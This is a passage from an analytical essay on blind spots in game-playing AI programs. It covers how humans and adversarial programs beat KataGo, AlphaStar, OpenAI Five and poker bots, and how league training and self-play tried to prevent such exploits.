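Shin and the players who use the cyclic attack have all beaten very strong programs, but Shin needed a handicap to do it. He took two extra stones, and had needed three in practice. He won by avoiding complications and protecting his lead, with moves that would also beat almost any human. Pelrine, using the cyclic attack, could give KataGo nine stones and still win, by starting a race to capture that a competent amateur in KataGo's position would win easily.

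In ordinary play, each extra stone makes the weaker player more likely to win, so the handicap that produces an even contest is a reasonable measure of the difference in strength. This measure doesn't work for the cyclic attack. Extra stones give KataGo a larger lead, but they don't correct its evaluation of the ring, and capturing a large enough group can outweigh the whole handicap. The stones may even help the attacker a little, by putting KataGo so far ahead that it searches less for danger.

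Nobody believes that Pelrine is far stronger than Shin, and a game between them would quickly disprove it. Yet that would follow if Pelrine's win were taken at face value, because it would make him more than nine stones stronger than KataGo.

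## What weaknesses did people find in AlphaStar?

People had far fewer chances to attack AlphaStar than KataGo because DeepMind didn't release the trained program, only game records and an outline of the training code. The evidence about its weaknesses comes from a few exhibition games, online games in which opponents weren't told they were playing AlphaStar, and DeepMind's own experiments.

### Ten wins in December 2018

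AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa won a one-game live rematch. Humans had then won one of eleven games, as Newcomb reported in *Have Hope, Humanity* (2019).

The ten wins covered a small part of StarCraft II. AlphaStar could play only Protoss, one of the three races, against Protoss players on a single map. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind, but TLO normally plays Zerg. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* reports that TLO had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and rated himself below professional level with that race, though still in the top percentile of players.

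AlphaStar was a group of separately trained networks, called agents. DeepMind worked out which mixture of agents was hardest for the rest of the group to exploit, and drew a different agent from that mixture for each game. This made AlphaStar hard to prepare for, but it also means the ten wins are little evidence of whether MaNa could have learned to beat any one agent by playing it repeatedly. MaNa said afterwards that the match had taught him how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

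### How MaNa won the live game

The eleventh agent started well. It raided MaNa's workers with fast flying units, and after about eight minutes it had three bases to his two. Its army was mostly stalkers, mobile walking units that earlier agents had controlled extremely well.

MaNa kept a small invisible scout near this army, and AlphaStar did nothing about it. He loaded two immortals, heavy units very effective against stalkers, into a flying transport and sent them to raid AlphaStar's main base. AlphaStar brought its whole army back to defend. Each time the transport flew out of sight, the army marched away, then came back when the transport returned. AlphaStar could have left some stalkers at home to trap the transport, but it kept moving nearly all of them together.

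The raids gave MaNa time to build more immortals and improve their weapons, while AlphaStar stayed with its basic units. When MaNa attacked, AlphaStar's army hesitated near its second base and lost. MaNa later said AlphaStar's worst trait was its stubborn refusal to move on to more advanced units. Synced says MaNa's own stalkers caused the distraction, but players who watched the game agree that the stalkers running back and forth were AlphaStar's.

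### Was it a blind spot?

This agent had to move a camera, as humans do, and saw about one screen at a time. The ten agents that had won could see everything on the map outside the fog at once. The new agent had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that the agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long, and that they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

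Korzekwa suspects that the agent lost mostly because it had to move a camera and had trained for only a short time. It seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to divide its army, as one would expect if it could no longer watch both places at once. In one of the earlier games, an agent had beaten an army full of immortals by attacking with stalkers from three directions at once, which would be much harder for an agent that has to move a camera.

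DeepMind thought the camera made little difference. On its internal leaderboard, the new agent was rated above 7,000, almost as high as a similar agent without a camera. But this rating came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so it didn't measure how the agent would handle a raid that those opponents didn't use.

MaNa had also played five earlier games, so he knew roughly what kind of opponent to expect. Perhaps every agent had a weakness that a professional could find within a few games, and MaNa found one in his sixth. Korzekwa thinks this is less likely than the other explanations but hard to dismiss. David Silver, who led the project with Oriol Vinyals, said DeepMind couldn't tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the different training opponents.

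The raid fits the definition of a blind spot, since MaNa created the situation on purpose and AlphaStar kept responding badly. However, the evidence comes from one game against one agent. Repeating the raid against all eleven agents would have shown whether they shared the weakness, but DeepMind has reported no such test.

### Did AlphaStar win through speed?

After the broadcast, many players argued that AlphaStar had won by controlling its units with inhuman speed and precision. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, but later clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

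Korzekwa examined these bursts in five-second stretches. In the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, where most of its actions mattered.

In 15 games between professionals, players' speed in combat usually peaked between 200 and 350 actions per minute. One professional won with a peak of 215, and Korzekwa doubts that anyone exceeded 450 without making unnecessary actions. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that speed substantially affected the match.

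AlphaStar was also more precise, because it gave orders directly to units and map coordinates and never had to hit a moving target with a mouse. Its speed limit still allowed bursts. According to Vinyals, an agent could act at a rate of 600 actions a minute for five seconds if it stayed below 300 over the full minute, so it could save actions for battles.

DeepMind tightened the rules for a later version, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. If the two limits count actions in the same way, the new one cut the fastest bursts by more than half. In online games as Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions a minute and its human opponents 165, but the humans had much faster bursts. TLO, by then a project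 adviser and co-author of the paper, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

Speed may also have affected what AlphaStar learned. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different limits on how fast they could act, then rated them against a fixed set of opponents. Halving the normal limit barely changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling the limit lowered the rating to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that faster agents spent more of their training refining unit control and less of it learning varied strategies. If so, superhuman control helped AlphaStar win games but also left gaps in its strategy. The live game is consistent with this, because an army made up almost entirely of stalkers is a much better choice for a player who can control them perfectly.

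### How league training works

AlphaStar doesn't search ahead as KataGo does, so it has to learn a good response to each strategy during training. Ordinary self-play tends to neglect some strategies. DeepMind gives the example of three Protoss units that counter one another like rock, paper and scissors. An agent that finds one unit easier to use practises with it more and gets worse with the other two. Strategies that use those two then look weaker than they are, and the agent may abandon them and forget how to beat them.

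AlphaStar's networks first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This imitation alone produced agents better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents, four for each race, then trained for 44 days in a league against one another and frozen copies saved along the way. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players, including these copies.

| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the human-imitating network |
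|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance each time it adds a copy |

A main agent has to beat everyone, while a main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can specialise in a strategy that would lose to many other players. While it wins fewer than 20% of its games, it practises against older versions of the main agents. A copy of it joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after four billion training steps. A league exploiter looks for strategies that beat every player in the league, including the other exploiters. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends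 who help a player improve by playing to expose the player's flaws.

The league also has to decide how often an agent meets each opponent. For an agent *A* choosing among a set of frozen players 𝒞, Vinyals and colleagues set the probability of playing *B* to

$$\Pr(B)=\frac{f\big(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B]\big)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}f\big(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C]\big)},\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$$

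The function *f*<sub>hard</sub> gives more weight to opponents that the agent usually loses to, and a larger *p* widens the relative gap between their weights and those of easier opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time, but beats one exploiter only 5% of the time. If it chose opponents uniformly at random, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games. With *f*<sub>hard</sub> and *p* = 2, it would meet the exploiter in about 78%.

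Without this weighting, training would do little to fix the problem, because losses to the exploiter lower the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. The weighting pushes training towards better worst-case results, at least against opponents already in the league. Main exploiters and struggling agents can instead use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength and avoids wasting games on opponents they have little chance of beating.

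League training therefore includes the kind of attack used on KataGo, but against a victim that keeps learning. The league's exploiters start from human play, however, and each agent receives a penalty for straying from it. Human data was necessary to find good strategies, as agents trained without any reached a rating of only 149. Relying on human play may also make the exploiters less likely to find an attack that no human has thought of, like the cyclic attack.

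### Did it make AlphaStar harder to exploit?

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, in shorter training runs with only Protoss agents on one map. To compare entire leagues, they used a measure called relative population performance:

$$\text{RPP}=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,P_{ij}\,q_j$$

Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is how often player *i* from one league beats player *j* from another, and *p* and *q* are the mixtures that make each league hardest for the other to exploit. A high score means that a league can exploit its rival without being easy to exploit itself.

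| League | Rating of its main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, and they also made the main agents stronger. A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. The last column shows an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, so a low figure is a sign of forgetting.

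| Choice of opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, with more games against the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half the hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by plain self-play typically lost more than half their games against some earlier version of themselves, even though their ratings were nearly as high as those of agents trained with the combined method.

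In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among Protoss players that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents did increasingly well against 17 strategies held out of training, such as early attacks with flying units. Main exploiters became less successful over time. These results are good evidence that league training reduced forgetting and taught the main agents to handle many specialised strategies.

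These results don't show how AlphaStar would fare against a determined new attacker. Relative population performance only counts strategies that one of the leagues has already learned. The researchers don't report freezing the finished main agents and training a new adversary against them until it won. The slow start of the attack on KataGo suggests that declining results for the league's exploiters could mean either that few weaknesses remained or that the exploiters' training ended too early.

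### Grandmaster on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind began entering AlphaStar in ranked games on StarCraft II's European server, against players who had agreed to take part. The final version played 30 games with each of the three races and won 61 of the 90. It reached Grandmaster with all three races, a league for the top 200 players in each region, and its average rating was higher than that of 99.8% of ranked players.

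TLO's own rating, based on his 200 most recent games, was about 6,334. Vinyals and colleagues give the formula that the game uses to predict results from ratings. For players of well-established rating, it is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{player 1 wins})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{568}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying it to TLO and AlphaStar gives the last column of the table.

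| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | TLO's predicted win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 54% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 69% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 81% |

These are predictions rather than game results, and 30 games give only a rough rating. But they make it clear that Grandmaster rank didn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. AlphaStar was very strong, but a professional could expect to beat it, whereas KataGo was far better than any human in ordinary play when people found its blind spot.

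Opponents also had little chance to adapt to AlphaStar. It played under anonymous names, and the final version used several accounts to make it harder to recognise. DeepMind had stopped testing an earlier version because its identity became known after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues say they wanted to measure AlphaStar's strength under stable conditions, and that the results don't directly measure how well people could exploit it in repeated play.

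### Weaknesses in the ladder games

Players who suspected they had met AlphaStar shared recordings of their games. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch player, beat an unknown opponent during a livestream. Near the end, the opponent flew workers in to attack Lowko's base and, in a lost position, lifted its own buildings off the ground. The recording showed that the opponent never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that skilled players rely on to select units.

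AlphaStar made more damaging mistakes in other games. It blocked itself into its base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy unit, and kept using tactics that weren't working. Korzekwa considers these mistakes similar to the one MaNa had exploited. DeepMind quotes MaNa as saying of the ladder version that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

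*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), an essay by a former regular viewer of professional StarCraft, describes a game in which AlphaStar surrounded its new units with its own factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have lifted one out of the way. Instead it destroyed one and started rebuilding it before the units could leave. A reader traced the game to the mid-training version, so it isn't direct evidence about the final version.

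The essay argues that AlphaStar had learned what good players do without learning why they do it. A player who knows what a wall of buildings is for will leave a gap for the army. One commenter replied that this kind of reasoning is just another computation, and that a larger network might learn it with the same methods. They disagree about whether larger networks would stop making such errors, and AlphaStar's games can't settle that because DeepMind trained it at only one size.

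Observers also criticised AlphaStar's scouting. It watched for approaching armies and moved to meet them, but it was worse at checking which buildings an opponent had and changing its plans accordingly. In a November 2019 interview, Vinyals and TLO showed examples of AlphaStar looking for particular buildings, but agreed that scouting was one of its weaker skills and that this limited the strategies it could use.

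Some of AlphaStar's odd habits were not weaknesses. For example, it built more workers than its bases seemed to need, apparently as insurance against raids, and nobody seems to have found a way to exploit this. Top players discussed the practice but had not adopted it by the end of 2020.

None of these accounts describes a single unusual strategy that reliably beat AlphaStar on the ladder. In a players' discussion that includes a post by youngjiddle (2019), one participant claims that AlphaStar would walk into the same trap repeatedly, citing a long game against a Zerg player. Repetition within a game resembles what happened against MaNa. The participant also claims that an early surprise attack would crush AlphaStar, but this is only a prediction.

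### Games against Serral and others

AlphaStar played again in November 2019 at BlizzCon, the game publisher's convention, and beat the Finnish player Serral, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. Serral plays Zerg, and AlphaStar used Protoss in three games, Terran in one and Zerg in one. One participant in the discussion that youngjiddle joined called it a match between Zerg players, which seems to be a mistake. Another pointed out that Serral didn't have his own equipment or keyboard settings, a handicap in a game that depends so much on speed.

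The essay's writer later added an account of the match. AlphaStar won its Protoss games with excellent economic management and precise control, even though it left gaps between its buildings that Serral's units could use to reach its workers. Two of its four wins were very close. In the game it lost, as Terran, AlphaStar built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack and kept building them after Serral had switched to more powerful units, which easily defeated them.

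The writer suspects that the league's Zerg agents never learned to play the late game well, so its Terran agent never had to learn to counter strong late-game Zerg play. KataGo was unprepared for rings of stones for much the same reason. League exploiters are meant to find such gaps, but a late-game strategy takes a long time to work, and an exploiter may win more easily with an early attack.

A streamer at the same event, also without familiar equipment, won seven of ten games against AlphaStar. A reader of the essay who watched the games thought the streamer had largely worked out how to beat it by the end, and guessed that the streamer would probably have won more than 90% of another hundred games. It isn't clear how closely the version at the event matched the one on the ladder. Still, this was one of the few times a person knowingly played AlphaStar many times in a row, which the anonymous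 ladder games had been designed to prevent.

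## What weaknesses did people find in OpenAI's Dota 2 players?

OpenAI twice invited the public to beat its Dota 2 programs, so people had far more chances to look for weaknesses than with AlphaStar. In 2017, visitors to a tournament played more than 1,000 games against OpenAI's one-on-one program. In 2019, teams played more than 7,000 games against OpenAI Five, which controls a full team.

In the full game, each team tries to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and towers guard each lane. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes and attack whatever they meet. Heroes grow stronger by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and they spend the gold they earn on items. A one-on-one game takes place around a single lane, and a player wins by destroying a tower or killing the opposing hero twice.

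### The one-on-one program of 2017

The one-on-one program learned through self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the program's results against professionals that August, including 10–0 against Arteezy, 6–0 against Sumail (the top one-on-one player), and 2–0 against the former world champion Dendi. Sumail called the program unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

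Another professional, Pajkatt, had won one of three games a few days earlier. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, much sooner than usual, then baited the program into a fight and healed himself during it. The program was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand. In training, its opponents could only choose from a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved, and none of them included an early wand. OpenAI then added that option.

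The public games took place at The International, Dota 2's world championship. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three kinds.

Some players led the program's creeps away by attracting each new wave as it appeared behind the program's front tower, until dozens of creeps were chasing them around the map. With no creeps to defend it, the tower eventually fell. A program is unlikely to discover this trick in self-play. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the longer and more specific the series of actions needed to earn a reward, the less likely a program is to explore it. If neither side ever leads the creeps away, the program doesn't learn to stop it.

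Others bought two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made their heroes much faster than the program's at the start. They could chase its hero down for an early kill, and then needed only one more to win. OpenAI thought the fix would be similar to the one for the magic wand, which suggests that the program hadn't trained against this combination either.

The third method was to kill the program's hero at the start of the game by landing three to five "razes" in quick succession. Razes are short-range blasts that are hard to aim. The program had presumably met few opponents who risked everything on such an early attack. But this is the least convincing example of a blind spot because it took so much skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 99.99% of players were below 7,500.

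OpenAI had already tried a more general remedy. It reported in 2018 that one tester kept beating an earlier version until the developers increased the random variation in units' health, speed and starting level during training, after which the tester began to lose. This method exposes a program to a wider range of fights without anyone having to identify the exploit first, but it doesn't directly train the program against a new plan, such as luring the creeps away.

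### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI Five uses five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat older strategies. Berner and colleagues give each past version *i* a score *q<sub>i</sub>* and choose opponents by

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}},\qquad q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i}\ \text{ whenever the current program beats version } i$$

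Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of playing version *i*, *N* is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. If the current program wins a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of its games against version *i*, each game against a past version lowers *q<sub>i</sub>* by *p<sub>i</sub>* × *w<sub>i</sub>* × η/(*Np<sub>i</sub>*) = η*w<sub>i</sub>*/*N* on average. The scores of versions that nearly always lose fall fastest, so the program plays more of these games against versions that can still beat it.

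AlphaStar's league also favoured difficult opponents, but some of its agents were trained only to find weaknesses. OpenAI Five trained only against itself and its past versions. Random changes to heroes, items and starting conditions added variety, but the program had no practice against strategies that no version had adopted.

### The matches of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI Five played its first major public match on 5 August 2018, against four former professionals and another very strong player. It won the first two games easily. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and the audience deliberately picked a bad combination. According to OpenAI (2018), the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began; the estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the program lost.

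This loss is weak evidence of a blind spot. An opponent can't normally choose the other team's heroes, and the program estimated its chances of winning accurately, whereas KataGo misjudges its chances when it is about to lose a ring of stones.

The other losses that month are more informative. The table combines the major matches that Berner and colleagues list, starting with this one.

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five | Length of its wins (minutes) | Length of its losses (minutes) |
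|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Former professionals | 2 of 3 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 of 3 | 17 | 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 of 1 | none | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0 of 1 | none | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 of 3 | 49, 48, 32 | none |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 of 4 | 24, 25, 28, 26 | none |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 of 3 | 17, 32, 28 | none |
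| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 of 2 | 38, 21 | none |

In August 2018, all three of the program's wins took less than 25 minutes and all five of its losses took more than 35. Any team that falls behind early tends to lose quickly, but the pattern also fits Berner and colleagues' description of the program's early style. It preferred large group fights to gathering resources, so it won quickly if the fights went well but could fall far behind, with no way to recover, if its opponents avoided them. Team Secret lost the first game of its private match against the program in 17 minutes, then won the next two, perhaps because it had learned what to avoid.

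OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game against paiN Gaming and the Chinese players at The International. PaiN won through a series of strategic attacks on the program's buildings. Less than a week before the first game, OpenAI had removed a rule that gave every hero an invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. The couriers had brought a steady supply of healing, which let the heroes attack constantly. The program had little time to adjust to the change, but OpenAI said that this hadn't caused the losses and that the program needed more training, fewer bugs and less hand-written logic.

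Eight months later, with eight times as much training computation, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose heroes for the first game to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play. About five minutes in, OG killed three of the program's heroes in quick succession, and the program's estimate of its chance of winning fell. By about the 18th minute, OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's heroes in a row and estimated its chance of winning at 95%.

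Both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the rules banned items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million from all 117. OpenAI had trained versions with up to 25 heroes, but their play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the match. OpenAI Five was therefore world-class at a restricted form of Dota 2, and the restrictions left opponents fewer ways to surprise it.

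### The public Arena

Five days after the match, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to everyone in an event called the Arena, which ran from 18 to 21 April. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program and wanted to see how far this was also true of OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019). Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against it, of which OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42.

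However, the program's wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned. Some teams quit as soon as they saw an unfavourable choice of heroes.

| Games counted | Number of games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.58% |
| Only games played to the end | 4,117 | 42 | 1.02% |

OpenAI's program won 99.4% of its public matches if every abandoned game counts as a loss for the humans, and 99.0% if those games are left out. The first rate is probably closer to the truth, since most people who quit were losing, though a few had technical or personal reasons. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs the 99.4% rate with the program's 4,075 wins, but that count includes only completed games.

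The 42 human wins came from only 29 teams, less than 1% of those that played, and one team won ten games in a row. That leaves at most 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three in a row, but this conflicts with OpenAI's totals. Those three teams would have at least nine wins and the remaining 25 at least one each, which makes at least 34.

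Most of the players who beat the program were experts. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat it in competitive games, with an average rating of 6,500, and says 63% of them held Dota 2's highest rank. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, after the program had won 459 games. No strategy seems to have let ordinary players win repeatedly, as the cyclic attack did in Go.

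### Ten wins in a row

The team that won ten games in a row had found a way of playing that worked most of the time. Luck can't explain the streak. If humans had a 1% chance in each completed game, they would win a given run of ten about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. Even a team with a 74% chance in each game would win ten in a row only one time in twenty.

ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes the method as split-pushing. Players separated to attack along different lanes and avoided large team fights, which the program was very good at. Five heroes who stay together can't defend three lanes at once, even if they win every fight they reach.

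The players also killed the program's creeps before they could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage unless the attacker's creeps are nearby, so when the program's heroes marched to the base as a group, they struggled to destroy anything there.

The human players used invisibility to attack buildings and escape before the program's heroes could catch them. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items that increase damage to buildings. The program was slow to come back and defend it.

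In 2018, PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted someone who predicted something similar: people couldn't win on mechanical skill and would have to use fog, items and hero abilities in unexpected ways. The strategy also resembles what worked that August, when opponents who survived the early fights usually won.

The program's training helps explain the gap. During the Arena weekend, one of OpenAI's developers said in an online discussion posted by the developer nadipity that the program coordinated group attacks better than humans do, but underestimated how well they would work against humans because it only ever played itself. Its opponents in training defended as well as it attacked, and presumably preferred to fight as a group too. The developers had earlier noticed heroes gathering in one lane and penalised them for leaving randomly assigned lanes, but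 a later experiment showed that the penalty had little benefit.

This looks like a blind spot, but none of the accounts includes the program's estimates of its chances in those games. The program may have correctly estimated that it was losing but failed to find a good response. That would be a different failure from KataGo's, which was to overestimate its chances of winning.

### Weaknesses that training couldn't reach

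Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from hand-written scripts more than from self-play. The scripts chose which items to buy, which to keep ready for use and how to run the courier. Players normally counter invisible heroes by buying items that reveal them, so the program may have been unable to learn a full defence while a script controlled its purchases. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, agreed that the scripts were a clear weakness that training wouldn't fix, though ONE Esports quotes him as saying the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

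Other gaps came from information the program didn't receive. In the developers' discussion, one participant explained that it couldn't detect where an enemy had cast Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, so its heroes walked into the area, lost health and walked out. A developer agreed that the team had missed some of the information players get on screen.

It also made poor use of wards, which are items that reveal part of the map. It sometimes placed four in the same spot, and the developers guessed that it was emptying its inventory to make room for better items.

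### More training or more practice?

OpenAI responded to its 2018 losses by training the program more, and the results support that approach. The program won all 12 of its later games on the list. Two of these, against Team Lithium, lasted more than 48 minutes, so the program no longer depended on a quick win. OpenAI found that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the version from The International, although the test used newer game rules that favoured the later version.

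Berner and colleagues then trained another program from scratch on the final rules, with about a fifth of the computation, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. OpenAI Five was evidently far from the best this method could produce. But both programs had learned through self-play, so their games against each other don't show whether the new one could handle split-pushing. KataGo, for example, kept getting stronger through self-play without learning to judge rings.

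Brockman found the Arena encouraging. He told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the easy exploits that usually beat hand-written game programs. His reading of the figures is fair, and the result was a clear improvement on 2017. Players exchanged ideas online throughout the weekend, so a simple trick would probably have produced more than one long winning streak.

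On the other hand, WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that everyone faced the same version of the program, so teams could repeat whatever had worked. OpenAI had exported that version a few days earlier and didn't train it on the Arena games. One developer said those games would have made almost no difference, because a single minute of training produced more play than the whole Arena had by then.

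People can change their strategy after far fewer games than the program can. After losing, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and that over 50 games it would start winning "very very reliably". Irpan (2019), who quotes him, predicted before the Arena opened that somebody would find an unusual strategy the program couldn't handle. The ten-win team came close to confirming this, though it isn't clear that less skilled players could have copied the team.

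Participants also had little practice against the program. GamesBeat reports that they played it for an average of two and a half hours over the weekend, enough for about three games of normal length. The overall win rate therefore mostly reflects teams facing an unfamiliar opponent, and is weak evidence of how a strong team would do after weeks of practice.

*On the Measure of Intelligence (2019)* distinguishes handling new examples of familiar situations from handling situations that a system's developers never foresaw. A system can do the first without the second, and OpenAI Five did the first extremely well. To test the second properly, OpenAI could have let the best teams keep practising against the frozen program, then trained it against their strategies and seen how long the fix worked. Instead, it closed the Arena after four days and retired the program from competition.

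## Do strong players of other games have such gaps?

KataGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned largely by playing against themselves, in games too large to solve. Many other strong programs did too, so serious gaps might be common. Researchers have looked for gaps in programs that play poker, football and fighting games, and chess players spent decades looking for them in chess engines. These searches varied greatly in thoroughness, from algorithms that could query a program millions of times to one person playing a few dozen games.

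### Another attack on a Go program

Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against two Go programs built to AlphaZero's design, each examining 800 positions a move. One program's value network learned from the final results of games, and the other's learned from its own evaluations 25 steps later. The second program was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, but it was also easier to exploit. The attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the second program and 20% against the first.

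Both figures understated the problem. When Timbers and colleagues instead raised the victim's search in steps, from 1 position a move to 800, the attacker's results rose to "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the training curve as showing a 90% win rate against a victim without search, but 65% against one searching 800 positions a move. The lower figure is the safer estimate for the program at full strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that this victim played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human.

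This attack shows that KataGo wasn't unusually fragile for a Go program. Finding out whether Go is an unusual game requires evidence from other games.

### Poker programs worse than folding

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet over four rounds as five shared cards appear. They can bet any amount up to what they have left. Before the deal, one player must make a bet called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mBB) per hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 mBB per hand.

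The game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so the best programs of 2016 solved a smaller version of it. They treated similar hands as identical, considered only a few bet sizes, and computed near-perfect play for this simplified game. When an opponent bet some other amount, the programs responded as if it were a similar size from the simplified game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four competition programs of this kind with an attacker that does no learning at all. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. After every action, it multiplies each probability by how often the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales them to add up to one. To choose its own move, it assumes that there will be no more betting afterwards. It then values a bet of *a* chips,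 on top of the *c* chips it needs to stay in, at

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

where *P* is the pot, *f* is the probability that the program folds, and *w* is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, the attacker faces no bet, and its poor hand wins 20% of the time. Checking is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker still wins 20% of the time when called, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds. The attacker therefore bluffs whenever it knows the program folds too often.

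| Program | Attacker's winnings when it could only call or fold (mBB per hand) | Attacker's best result (mBB per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |
| Experimental program with no grouping of cards | −424 | 2,403 |

In the 2016 competition, the top three programs beat each other by at most 24 mBB a hand, but all four competition programs in the table lost more than 3,000 mBB a hand to this simple attacker. They would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was easier to exploit. The stronger of the two Go programs wasn't the safer one either.

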